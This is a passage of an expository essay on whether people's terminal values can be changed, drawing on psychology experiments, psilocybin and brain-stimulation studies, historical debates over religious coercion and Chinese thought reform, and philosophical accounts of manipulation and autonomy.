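Researchers have also tried to change people's feelings about something directly, by repeatedly showing it to them alongside pleasant or unpleasant things. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning. It resembles the exercise of picturing the bacteria in a kiss, except that the unpleasant image need not be related to what it is paired with.

*Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) reviews 115 studies that used this procedure to change attitudes or behaviour. Across 505 results from 23,845 participants, the average effect was g = 0.21. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had the conditioning would score higher than about 58 per cent of those who did not. The effect was smaller when researchers waited before measuring it. Some evidence suggested that researchers had published successes more often than failures, but the studies varied too much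 to be sure. The review concludes that the procedures are "minimally efficient".

An attitude to an object is also very different from a terminal value. Suppose a clinician shows the man his neighbour's photograph a hundred times, always beside pictures of puppies. He might come to dislike the neighbour slightly less, at least for the afternoon. But his view of how an insult must be answered, which is what would lead him to attack, would probably be the same as before.

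### Altered records of one's own opinions

False information about oneself has had a larger effect in experiments. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at a Swedish university to mark on a tablet, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all elementary school pupils. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had supported a proposal now appeared to have opposed it. Half the participants only had to read out their position, and the others also had to explain it.

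Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, but they accepted 52 per cent of the altered ones as their own. When they then rated the proposals again on paper, the altered answers they had accepted had moved about 22 points further towards the false position than the ones they had corrected. When they rated the proposals once more about a week later, the gap was still about 13 points. By then, 41 per cent of the accepted answers were on the opposite side of the scale from the original, compared with 12 per cent of the unaltered answers.

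Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 people and got much the same result, with gaps of about 21 points immediately afterwards and 14 after a week. In the two experiments together, people who had to explain an answer they had wrongly accepted as their own moved about 10 points further than those who only read it out, and this extra shift did not noticeably fade during the week. How long they spoke made no difference. They seem to have convinced themselves by giving reasons for an opinion they had never expressed.

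The change may well last longer than a week, but nobody knows, because the researchers then told all the participants about the trick. The change was also in people's views on policies, which they usually support for the sake of something else. A woman who wants every child to learn to read may support homework help. If the tablet falsely shows that she opposed it, she might explain that the money would be better spent on teachers. She would have changed her mind about the policy, but she would still want every child to learn to read.

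The method would probably fail with the man. Participants were most likely to notice a false answer if their original opinion was extreme and they were confident of it. He would remember his view of honour very firmly, so it would be hard to convince him that he had once called it unimportant. A younger brother with no settled view of the feud would be an easier target. His uncles could tell him that he had sworn revenge at their father's funeral and ask him to explain why he had felt so strongly.

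### Psilocybin

Drugs can affect a person whether or not they are given anything to believe. Much of the recent research on drugs and values concerns psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took a single dose of 10 mg or 25 mg of psilocybin, or a placebo. Eight days and 85 days later, the volunteers rated how much various concerns had shrunk or grown since the experience, from −2 to +2.

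At 85 days, the volunteers reported that their concern for others had grown by an average of 0.53 after the lower dose and 0.66 after the higher one, compared with 0.15 after the placebo. Both psilocybin groups also reported more appreciation of life and a stronger search for meaning. Concern with worldly achievement fell by 0.24 after the lower dose, but the higher dose did not clearly differ from the placebo on this measure. Those who had felt a more intense, blissful sense of unity during the session tended to report larger changes.

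These changes lasted for nearly three months, but they were self-reported, and nobody measured the volunteers' values before the dose. Most of the volunteers could probably also tell whether they had taken a hallucinogen, and 37 per cent had used psilocybin before, so they may have reported the changes they expected it to cause. The volunteers did complete a standard personality questionnaire before and after the dose, and the groups did not differ on it. The company that makes the drug paid for the trial.

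Other studies do little to fill these gaps. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, people who took psilocybin at a meditation retreat reported more change four months later than those who took a placebo, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.19. But they too were judging their own change, on a version of the same questionnaire. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of effects in the days and weeks after people take such drugs, lists six studies that measured particular traits, values or attitudes. Of the traits, values and attitudes measured, only optimism had been tested more than once.

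A drug might also help people live by the values they already have. In *Psychological flexibility as a mechanism of change in psilocybin-assisted therapy*, depressed patients reported living more in keeping with their values after psilocybin than before it, and still did so at 16 weeks. Two weeks after the dose, however, their scores were not significantly higher than after a placebo. Suppose a father has always wanted to play with his children but has been too depressed to get off the sofa. If he starts playing with them again, he will seem like a different man to his family, but he has regained the ability to pursue an end he already had.

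Psilocybin was much less selective than the pill Gandhi refuses. It shifted several ratings at once, and the researchers could not choose which. The volunteers had also agreed to take it and attended a preparatory session. If the man came home from a psilocybin session saying that he loved everyone, his mother should wait a few months and then see how he reacts when someone mentions the insult.

### Electrodes in the brain

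In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that send regular electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient who developed a new want after this treatment. Mr B., a Dutch man, had suffered from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, and his symptoms became mild within about six months. Around that time he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never cared much about music, and for decades his favourites had been the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. He then bought all of Johnny Cash's records and played almost nothing else for years.

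When his stimulators ran down, Mr B. ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites, so the stimulation probably sustained the new taste. He also seems to have liked the music for itself, since he listened to it without any further purpose. Mantione and colleagues considered whether it was a new compulsion, but he felt no anxiety before listening and no distress if someone stopped him.

The doctors could not rule out that the stimulation had made him more confident and that the songs suited his new mood. He called himself "Mr. B. II" and felt like the hero of a film when he played them. If he wanted the songs only for that feeling, then the feeling was his final end, and the stimulation may not have given him a new one, since most people already want to feel good. This is also only one patient, and the doctors had not been trying to change his taste in music. The change lasted only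 as long as the current, so if stimulation suppressed a man's wish for revenge in the same way, he would be dangerous again whenever the battery ran out.

Studies of larger groups have mostly looked at traits and behaviour. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, relatives of 40 patients said that the patients thought ahead less three months after treatment began. *Becoming more oneself?* points out that the patients themselves noticed no such change, which is a reason to distrust self-reports after any treatment that affects judgement. But acting without thinking ahead is a problem of impulse control, which can occur without a change in values. A man who spends his daughter's school fees on a motorcycle may still want her to be educated, and may be horrified the next day.

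Stimulation can also make someone more careful. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing* (Heldmann, Berding and colleagues, 2012), a man with severe alcohol addiction took fewer risks in a gambling task with the stimulator on than with it off, though he may have wanted to win just as much in both cases.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, measured more directly what patients care about. They asked patients awaiting surgery for Parkinson's disease to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Answers included kindness, humour and independence. The 49 patients who completed the study rated how strongly they showed each of their three characteristics before surgery and again after 6 and 12 months. On average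 the ratings rose. Of the 43 sizeable changes in individual ratings, 38 were increases. Four patients reported a sizeable loss. The patients' caregivers gave similar ratings.

Fears that stimulation routinely turns patients into different people therefore look exaggerated. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* describes earlier work by some of the same researchers, which also found no significant change in patients' values, judging by their favourite activities. But Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, note a lack of randomised trials, without which it is hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease and of changes in medication. And because the surgeons were treating movement problems, their results cannot show what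 would happen if someone deliberately tried to change a patient's values.

### Brain disease and injury

Disease provides the strongest evidence that a physical change can make a person stop caring about something. In the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, conduct and feeling change early, often before 65, while memory remains relatively intact, according to *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*. A woman with the disease may remember her husband's birthday but not mind that he is crying.

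*Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that sympathy had declined in 91 per cent of 22 patients with this variant. Someone who used to want other people's happiness for its own sake and is now indifferent to it has lost a terminal value without being argued out of it. But 96 per cent of the patients were also apathetic, and 86 per cent were impulsive. When a grandfather stops phoning his grandchildren, his family may be unable to tell whether he no longer cares about them or can no longer get himself to do anything.

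Some patients seem to keep their values but lose the ability to act on them. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* notes that they may understand what they are doing, and sometimes admit that it was wrong, yet be unable to stop themselves because the disease has damaged the circuits that inhibit behaviour. A patient who steals chocolate and is ashamed of it still appears to value honesty. If he feels no shame, but would have been mortified ten years earlier, the disease may have changed that value as well. Shame is only a rough guide, however, because patients can learn to say what their doctors want to hear.

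Brain injury may change how much people care without changing what they care about. Mass General Brigham's *Brain circuit tied to political intensity identified* describes a study of 124 male American veterans with penetrating head wounds. Damage to one brain circuit was linked to how intensely they were involved in politics, and the link was similar for liberals and conservatives. This evidence is indirect because the researchers questioned the veterans 40 to 45 years after their injuries and relied on their memories of their earlier politics (Northwestern University, *Study identifies brain areas that influence political intensity*, 2025).

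A doctor who wanted to treat the man's concern for honour would have to avoid such a general effect. A drug that dulled all his feelings might keep the neighbour safe while the man took it, but it could also leave his children with a father who no longer cares whether they come home.

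## Whether threats and force can change a value

A judge can threaten to imprison the man whose family was insulted if he doesn't leave his neighbour alone. The threat may well keep him at home, but that doesn't show whether it could also make him care less about honour. The longest argument about whether threats can change values concerned religion, because rulers wanted their subjects to believe the right doctrine as well as attend the right church.

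### Augustine changes his mind

Augustine was a bishop in Roman North Africa, where many Christians belonged to a breakaway church, the Donatists. The emperors passed laws that punished them with penalties such as fines and exile. In *Letter 93* (408), Augustine admits to a bishop of a small Donatist sect that he had once wanted the church to rely on argument alone, because he feared that force would fill it with people who only pretended to be Catholics. His colleagues changed his mind by pointing to results. His own town had once been wholly Donatist and had converted for fear of the laws, but its people now detested the Donatists so much that it was hard to believe the town had ever been Donatist.

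Augustine reports that some converts said they had long wanted to become Catholics but were afraid of offending their own party. Others said they had accepted the Catholic arguments but could not break with the custom of their fathers. Some had never looked into the question until they stood to lose something by neglecting it. Others had believed rumours about what Catholics offered on the altar, and learned that these were false only when the law forced them into Catholic churches. Augustine thought that fear without teaching could look like tyranny, and that teaching without fear was less able to overcome habit. He compares the heretic to a delirious man whose friend ties him down, and who is grateful once the fever has passed.

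Most of these people could have converted without coming to value anything new. Those who feared their own party already wanted to convert, and the law made them more afraid to stay. Those who had believed the rumours corrected a factual mistake. The people who had been Donatists out of custom are more likely to have come to value something new, but the evidence is poor because they were speaking to Catholics while the laws were still in force, and someone pretending would have said the same things. A town can also change its church without any adult's values changing, if the parents conform only outwardly and their children grow up knowing only the new church.

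Augustine defended religious coercion with a parable in which a host tells his servants to compel people to come to his feast. Goldie, in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, calls the parable the central text for such coercion, and preachers were still using it when John Locke wrote against them.

### Locke and Proast

In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke argued that force cannot produce belief. A penalty works by giving someone a reason to choose differently, so it can directly affect only what he is able to choose. He can choose to go to church or recite a creed, but he cannot choose to believe the creed, because it is "only light and evidence that can work a change in men's opinions". Penalties can therefore produce worship without belief. Locke thought that God accepts only sincere worship, so a man who worships out of fear gains nothing and adds hypocrisy to his sins.

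Ordinary beliefs seem to work the same way. If someone offers a man a thousand pounds to believe that his brick house is made of glass, he can say he believes it, but the money gives him no evidence that it is true.

Locke added that even if force could change beliefs, it would save few souls. Princes disagree about religion, so most of them would force their subjects into error, and a person's salvation would depend on where he was born.

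The clergyman Jonas Proast agreed, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), that force cannot convince anyone by itself. But he thought it could help "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He observed that people usually take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, and then grow fond of it because it is theirs. They study only their own side and get angry with anyone who asks them to examine the other. He thought moderate penalties would make them ask whether a religion they had never examined was worth the trouble. He ruled out burning, maiming and starving people, because such cruelty usually makes the victims hate the persecutor's religion and the spectators admire the victims.

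A judge who followed Proast would fine the man for every meeting with the priest that he missed, but would not order him to forgive his neighbour. The judge would leave the priest to convince him.

Locke and Proast argued for years. Mack notes in *Locke on Toleration* that Locke's third letter runs to 405 pages in his collected works, and that he was working on a fourth when he died in 1704. Proast had said that force could serve "at a distance", and Locke suggested that it really served by accident, a remark Proast quotes in his reply, *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691). Locke also replied that even if force sometimes helped in this way, magistrates would still have no right to use it. He objected that Proast's penalties would fall on dissenters who had studied the question for years and miss churchgoers who had never thought about it. A fine that stops when someone conforms gives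 him a reason to conform, whether or not he has considered anything. And since every ruler thinks his own religion is the true one, permission to enforce the true religion would in practice allow every ruler to enforce his own.

These are good objections to Proast's policy, but they don't refute his factual claim. If a fine makes someone read a book and the book convinces him, force has contributed to a sincere belief.

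Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, calls Locke's main argument "inadequate and unconvincing". Ferg and Hall (2022), in *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration*, say that Waldron takes up Proast's criticism, which they take to be that a ruler can control the evidence from which people form their beliefs. If a state promotes only Catholic teaching, for example, many children will grow up sincerely believing that baptism washed away their original sin.

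Some of Locke's defenders think that Waldron attacked the wrong argument. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* locates Locke's case in the hostile reaction that persecution provokes in its victims, not in a sharp division between the will and the understanding. Stanton (2006), in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration*, argues that Locke and his contemporaries all assumed that force alone could not produce sincere belief. Many of them thought that the Fall had left people unable to turn towards the good unaided, so the magistrate had to push them into outward conformity in the hope that God's grace would then change them inwardly. On Stanton's reading, Locke's main point was that people can find their own way without this push.

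### From beliefs to values

Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, offers a reading that applies more directly to values. He thinks Locke's main objection was that force cannot give people the right intentions. If virtue depends on the right intentions, as many philosophers believe, then a man who gives to the poor only to avoid a fine is not generous, and a state cannot make people virtuous by force.

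Proast's reply works here too. A boy whose parents make him visit his grandmother every Sunday goes at first to avoid a row. If he still goes at thirty, when nobody would punish him for staying away, the threat can no longer be his reason. Bou-Habib's argument is convincing about the boy's first visits, but it does not settle what he will come to value as an adult.

Locke's original argument was that a threat cannot convince anyone of a doctrine because it is not evidence that the doctrine is true. This is harder to apply to values, because if Hume is right that passions are neither true nor false, a terminal value does not rest on evidence. Threats also easily create new desires. Once the judge mentions prison, the man wants to stay out of it, and he may therefore want to keep away from his neighbour.

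The man wants to keep away only as a means, though, and the judge cannot give him a new end in the same way. Suppose the judge promises to drop all charges on the day the man stops caring about honour. He would have an excellent reason to stop caring, and might even wish he could, but he could not do it simply by deciding to, just as he could not change a belief that way.

Threats may have more indirect ways to change values than to change beliefs, because people come to value things through practice as well as through argument. A mother can make her daughter practise the piano by threatening to stop her pocket money, and the daughter may come to love music by playing it. The threat could also have the opposite effect, since many adults dislike the piano because of such lessons.

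Suppose the mother stops enforcing piano practice. If the daughter never plays again, she was only complying. If she keeps playing for half an hour after school out of routine, but hardly notices when her mother sells the piano, she had a habit. If she starts walking to the church hall to use the piano there, she has probably acquired a new end, since she is now taking the trouble to find another way to play.

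A habit can last so long that it is easy to mistake for a new terminal value. Ferg and Hall point out that religious practices often outlast the beliefs behind them. A family may keep fasting on certain days even though none of them could say why. If a ruler had forced the fast on their great-grandparents, its survival would not show that anyone had ever valued it.

### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

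In the early 1950s, many Americans feared that the Chinese Communists had found a way to convert people by force. The Chinese government had imprisoned Western civilians, including students, doctors, businessmen and missionaries. Some insisted after their release that they had been American spies and that their captors had treated them leniently. There was no evidence that they had been spies, and by Western standards their treatment had been brutal. The Chinese Communists called their programme "thought reform", but Americans soon called it "brainwashing".

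*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) draws on interviews with 15 Americans who had been through coercive persuasion, and on information about them from three to five years after the experience. The researchers looked for people who had met the full force of the programme and had either changed or successfully resisted, so their sample cannot show what proportion of prisoners changed. They present their conclusions as hypotheses.

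The prisons combined physical hardship with constant pressure to confess. Guards controlled when prisoners could wash or use the toilet, and chained some of them. Prisoners lost touch with anyone who might have confirmed their old opinions. Most spent time in group cells, where cellmates who were trying to reform themselves accused and criticised the newcomer, sometimes until he found something to feel guilty about. One former prisoner said that isolation would have been "heaven" by comparison.

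Almost everyone confessed to something. Some signed statements that they thought were technically true and harmless. Others signed statements that they knew were false, and came home ashamed of themselves and furious with the Communists. Neither group had come to sympathise with communism. A very small group returned with new pro-Communist attitudes, but after a few weeks to a year they noticed how badly these attitudes fitted with their other beliefs and began to reconsider them.

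In another very small group, the change lasted. These people still judged themselves by standards they had learned in prison. They worried about being snobbish, felt uneasy about buying a house, and rejected old friends who now seemed frivolous and selfish. They cared more about the poor and were highly critical of the American economic system. But as far as Schein and colleagues could tell, none of them had switched their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists.

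This last group is the best evidence from the prisons that force can contribute to a new terminal value. These people kept caring about the underprivileged for years in the United States, where their views could no longer get them a shorter sentence. But some may have cared about such things before prison and only come to take them more seriously.

The account of a man who had resisted for two years suggests how such a change could happen. During a crisis in prison, he remembered stepping out of a friend's house in China and finding a man who had starved to death on the doorstep. He realised that he had felt more annoyance at having his day spoiled than sympathy for the dead man. As Proast would have expected, pressure had made him consider something he had ignored, and what he realised was still true when the pressure ended. But the same self-examination also led him to talk of his "espionage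 activities", although he had never been a spy in the ordinary sense, so the pressure had not helped him to tell a true accusation from a false one.

Proast also seems to have been right about cruelty. Schein and colleagues thought that a calm judge who invited a prisoner to examine his conscience had more influence than one who shouted threats, because shouting made the prisoner hostile. A prisoner who had seen even one act of Communist brutality might distrust everything his captors told him. Incompetence had a similar effect. Soldiers arrested one medical missionary for espionage because they mistook his staplers for telegraph keys. He concluded that the Communists were hopeless, and nothing that happened to him in prison changed his mind.

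The prisoners who changed most tended to be young, prone to guilt about their privileges, and without a firm commitment to any cause. The man with the insulted family has a cause, and uncles who will praise him for suffering for it, so imprisonment might well strengthen his attachment to honour. It could also damage his other attachments, as one former prisoner, whom the programme had not converted, reported feeling almost nothing when he heard that his brother had died.

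*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with a larger group, 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had left China. He too found very few lasting converts among the Westerners. The company people keep after their release probably matters a great deal. According to Global Dashboard's summary of Schein's work, former prisoners relearned American standards when they got home, except for a husband and wife who had been in prison together. They kept their new views, and each had someone at home who agreed.

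### Korea and later re-education

The evidence from prisoners of war is similar. Schein was one of the US Army psychologists who met prisoners returning from Korea in 1953. Many had collaborated, and the Army feared that the Chinese had converted them. Schein concluded that the indoctrination was "not very effective". The Chinese had obtained collaboration mainly by breaking up the prisoners' social ties, and most collaborators had not changed their political beliefs. When the war ended, more than 4,000 American prisoners went home and 21 refused. Even these 21 may not all have been converts, since a man who had informed on other prisoners had reason to fear going back.

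The effect of thought reform on the Chinese themselves is harder to judge. The government applied it to the whole population and could keep up the pressure for as long as it liked, so researchers could not see which changes would last once the pressure ended. In a later preface to his book, Lifton describes the Cultural Revolution of the late 1960s and early 1970s as an attempt by the ageing Mao Zedong to renew the revolution by calling on the young. The need for such a campaign may suggest that thought reform had not changed people's values, but the evidence is weak because many of the young had been small children during the first campaigns.

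It is no easier to tell whether more recent programmes changed people's values. From 2017, China detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang for political re-education. Former detainees have described reciting slogans and renouncing religious practices under guard. Their accounts are good evidence of what the authorities made people do, but researchers have not been able to question a representative group who could answer without fear. A man who no longer prays in public may have lost his faith or may be praying silently at home.

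### Recognising false conversion

The earlier sums about revenge can show why compliance depends on pressure and observation. In them, revenge was at first worth 2 to the man and staying at home 0. Suppose a judge now adds an extra penalty that he would count as a loss of 10, but only if the police catch him, and he puts the chance of that at q. The value of revenge becomes:

EV(revenge) = 2 − 10q

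He will stay at home if he thinks q is higher than 0.2. While a policeman stands at the corner, q is 0.5 and revenge is worth −3 to him. If the policeman leaves and q drops to 0.1, revenge is worth 1, and he attacks. He will also attack if the judge cancels the extra penalty, because revenge is then worth 2 whatever q is. But if he came to care much less about honour, he would stay at home in all these cases. His behaviour while the policeman is there is therefore almost no evidence of what he values. His mother would learn more from what he does when he thinks nobody would find out.

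The Chinese prisons had the same problem. Interrogators wanted sincere confessions and a false one could outrage them, so prisoners had good reason to learn to look sincere. One prepared his answers hours in advance, in case a cellmate asked what he was thinking. Another recalled that his cellmate, whispering while everyone else was asleep, said he was innocent and asked whether making up a crime would be a good strategy. The guards would have thought both of these cellmates were making progress with their reform.

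Sudden change after release is a fairly good sign that someone was pretending, but gradual change is harder to interpret. The former prisoners who praised their captors on reaching Hong Kong, and changed their minds months later, were already free when they spoke. Some may have sincerely held their new views for a time, then lost them because nobody around them agreed. A judge deciding whether a change will last should therefore wait more than a year and see how the man behaves among people who disapprove of the change.

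The way people talk about a change may also help show whether it is genuine. Schein and colleagues noticed that people whose new views later faded had often kept repeating the same points in Communist jargon. Those who changed lastingly relied less on stock phrases and seemed more at ease. They also applied their new standards to matters no interrogator had raised, such as buying a house. Applying the standards this way is better evidence than speaking fluently about them, because someone who is pretending usually has no reason to do so where nobody is checking.

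Continued good conduct can be misleading too. A man on parole is still under threat, and a man whose parole has ended may expect the police to keep watching him. He may also have no chance of revenge because the neighbour has moved away. To find out whether he has changed, his mother could see how he reacts when someone insults a friend's family, or listen to what he tells his sons about the feud when he thinks she is asleep.

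## Telling persuasion from manipulation

Suppose the man with the insulted family stops wanting revenge, and still doesn't want it years later when nobody is watching. His neighbour is equally safe whether the man changed during a year of talks with his uncle or because his doctor had been slipping a drug into his coffee. Most people would still object to the drug. Philosophers have two main tests that might explain why, one based on what the man thinks of his new value and the other on how he came to have it.

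### Whether he endorses the desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based his test on second-order desires. According to Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt, if an addict takes a drug although he wants to resist his craving, his will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. Frankfurt later wrote that a person is responsible for acting on a desire if he is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits reasonably well with the rest of his mind. By this test, the man's new calm is his own if he is glad he can shrug off the insult, but not if he sees the calm as a kind of cowardice that has come over him.

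The test is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that "identifying" with a desire could mean either acknowledging it or approving of it. Acknowledgement is too weak a requirement, since an addict can admit that his craving is part of him. Approval seems too strong, because a mother's love for a son who steals from her is still her own even if she wishes she could stop loving him.

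A more serious objection is based on two imaginary cases by the philosopher Alfred Mele, both quoted in De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. When Chuck was young, he enjoyed torturing animals but had some reservations, which he deliberately trained himself out of. He now kills people for pleasure. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. Her memories are intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

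Sally passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Chuck does, because the psychologists gave her both the desire and the endorsement of it. Many people would still say that Chuck is responsible for killing and Sally is not.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way". His defenders point out that some new parents and religious converts report sudden, radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, and other people still hold them responsible for what they do next. Michael McKenna suggests that Sally is responsible for the killing, but that Chuck is responsible for more overall because he is also responsible for his character.

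Even if these defences succeed, they do not excuse the psychologists. Frankfurt asked whether Sally is to blame for killing George, but judging a method requires knowing whether anyone may use it on her. She could be fully to blame for the killing and still have been terribly wronged. De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, whose values change in the same way because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Nobody has wronged Natalie, though she may be no more responsible than Sally.

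Manipulation can also produce endorsement without surgery. Several members of the Heaven's Gate cult had themselves castrated, apparently willingly. Metz (2025) argues that their wish did not reflect intact agency, although their leader's wish may have, and that abusive romances can damage agency in a similar way. A woman whose partner has spent three years teaching her to distrust her own opinions may sincerely say that she wants him to make all her decisions. Her approval is poor evidence that he treated her acceptably, because he set out to produce it.

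### How the value arrived

Mele concludes that a person's history affects whether he is responsible for what he does. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) restates his view that someone is not responsible for an act if four conditions hold. First, for years his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing. Second, he was responsible for having those values. Third, manipulators then changed them suddenly and radically, without his consent and through no fault of his own. Fourth, the change leaves him either unable to do otherwise, in the sense that Luther said he could do no other, or able to do otherwise only because of values the manipulators gave him.

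The principle also applies to improvements. If the psychologists had made Chuck as kind as Sally used to be, and he spent the next morning helping at a shelter, many people would say he deserved no credit for it. The doctor therefore can't defend drugging the man's coffee just by saying it made him gentler.

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* says that views of this kind hold that Sally acquired her attitudes in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life. In his version, John Christman asks whether a person would reject a value if she reflected on how she came to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* add that her approval does not count if her circumstances keep her from reflecting properly.

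Whether an influence is manipulative depends largely on consent. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed. It cites Ben Colburn's argument that influences a person is unaware of are wrong because they interfere with autonomy. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to make cigarettes taste foul is using his judgement to choose a method that bypasses it. The same would be true if he asked his doctor for a drug.

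Mele's condition covers only sudden changes, so it may not apply to a gang recruiter who spends two years turning a gentle boy into a killer. Mele offers it as only one way a person can fail to be responsible, and a method it doesn't cover may still be wrong. Christman's question fits the recruiter better because it can apply to a slow process. But if the gang has taught the boy that doubt is weakness, he may look back on those two years with gratitude. We would then have to ask whether the gang also shaped the judgement he uses to look back, and whether it shaped the judgement he would use to check that one. The usual way to stop this regress is to require that his reflection be free of manipulation, but that assumes we can already recognise manipulation.

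### Values nobody chose

The man learned about honour from his father and uncles before he was old enough to judge what they told him. If a value is a person's own only when he accepted it using his own judgement, then the man's concern for honour is not his own, and neither are anyone else's earliest values. The doctor could then claim to be removing something other people had put there.

Derk Pereboom makes a similar point about responsibility with four cases. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, and he decides to kill someone. In the second, they programme him in advance. In the third, growing up in a selfish society gives him the same tendencies. In the fourth, he becomes selfish in the ordinary way, in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between each case and the next, so if Plum is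 not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the last. McKenna starts from the last case instead. He thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and therefore about the Plum whose brain the scientists control.

We can judge a method without settling this dispute. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* says that autonomous people don't have to be the ultimate source of their values, but they must be able to assess them critically. The man did not choose his concern for honour, but he can ask himself whether it is worth his children's happiness. Unlike the drug, the uncle's talks use his ability to assess his values.

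Upbringing also causes the opposite problem for tests like Mele's, because a small child has little judgement to bypass. De Marco and Cyr make this point with Ernie, whom a goddess designs as a zygote so that he will perform a particular act thirty years later. She finishes her work before he has any capacities to bypass. Uncles who teach a four-year-old to hate the family next door might likewise pass the test, while a doctor who removed that hatred overnight would fail it.

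Forming a child's values is different from replacing an adult's. An adult already has values, which he may have worked hard to acquire, and replacing them destroys them. A child has to get values from somebody, and if his parents refused to teach him any, he would learn them from other children and television instead.

Parents can't avoid influencing a child, but that doesn't justify every deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes a similar point about a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. This doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out the door just before it closes.

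Indoctrination is the most serious charge against an upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports a common intuition that someone whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers". *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education* (Lopez, 2013) argues that indoctrination concerns values at least as much as beliefs, and that all institutional education involves some of it, because students have to acquire certain values before they can take part in a community's discussions. Lopez thinks the harm depends partly on how the new values relate to those the person already had. Military training, for example, may do little harm to a recruit who has always liked order but a lot to one who hates taking orders.

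Lopez is probably right that nobody can argue a toddler into caring about other people. A father teaches his daughter not to hit the baby long before she can follow an argument for the rule. We can better judge whether he is indoctrinating her by how he responds when she is ten and asks why the rule matters. If he answers her, and sometimes admits that she has a point, she is learning to judge what he taught her. The uncles who slapped their nephew for asking what the feud was about were training him not to question it.

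In 1980 Joel Feinberg proposed a further limit, which he called the child's right to an open future. Children cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, but adults can violate these rights in advance by removing the choice before the children grow up. Feinberg discussed Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A boy who leaves at fourteen is well prepared for an Amish farm but may never be able to become an engineer. Feinberg also replied to the worry that nobody chooses their earliest values. He argued that children help to shape themselves gradually. A six-year-old's small choices affect what she is like at ten, when she makes larger choices, so she never has to create herself from nothing.

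Claudia Mills objected that no upbringing can keep every future open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably never be a gymnast, and one who tries twenty hobbies for a month each may never learn what it is like to be devoted to one. Lopez also denies that open futures are important. These objections are stronger against a duty to keep as many options open as possible than against a duty to leave the child able to reject what her parents taught her. That ability requires some schooling, some contact with outsiders and a way to earn a living. The man may therefore bring up his sons to care about the family's honour, but he may not take them out of school at twelve to guard the house or have them swear on their grandfather's grave to kill the neighbour's sons.

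### Tears, omissions, stories and priests

The man's relatives, who have no team of psychologists, are more likely to try tears, carefully chosen facts, a story or a visit from the priest. It is harder to tell whether these methods bypass his judgement.

One popular theory defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits subliminal messages but not nagging or guilt trips, which are usually obvious to the person being pressured. Another theory counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, which covers too much. A driver may learn nothing new from a gruesome film about texting at the wheel, but few people would call the film manipulative. Appeals to the Golden Rule also work by getting people to imagine how something would feel.

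Robert Noggle's approach works better for emotional appeals. He suggested that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters, and an emotion should suit the situation. If the man feels pity when his mother shows him a photograph of the neighbour's daughter, his pity suits the situation, because the girl would lose her father. But if his cousin rings at two in the morning and makes him feel guilty by lying that his children already despise him, the guilt is based on a false belief.

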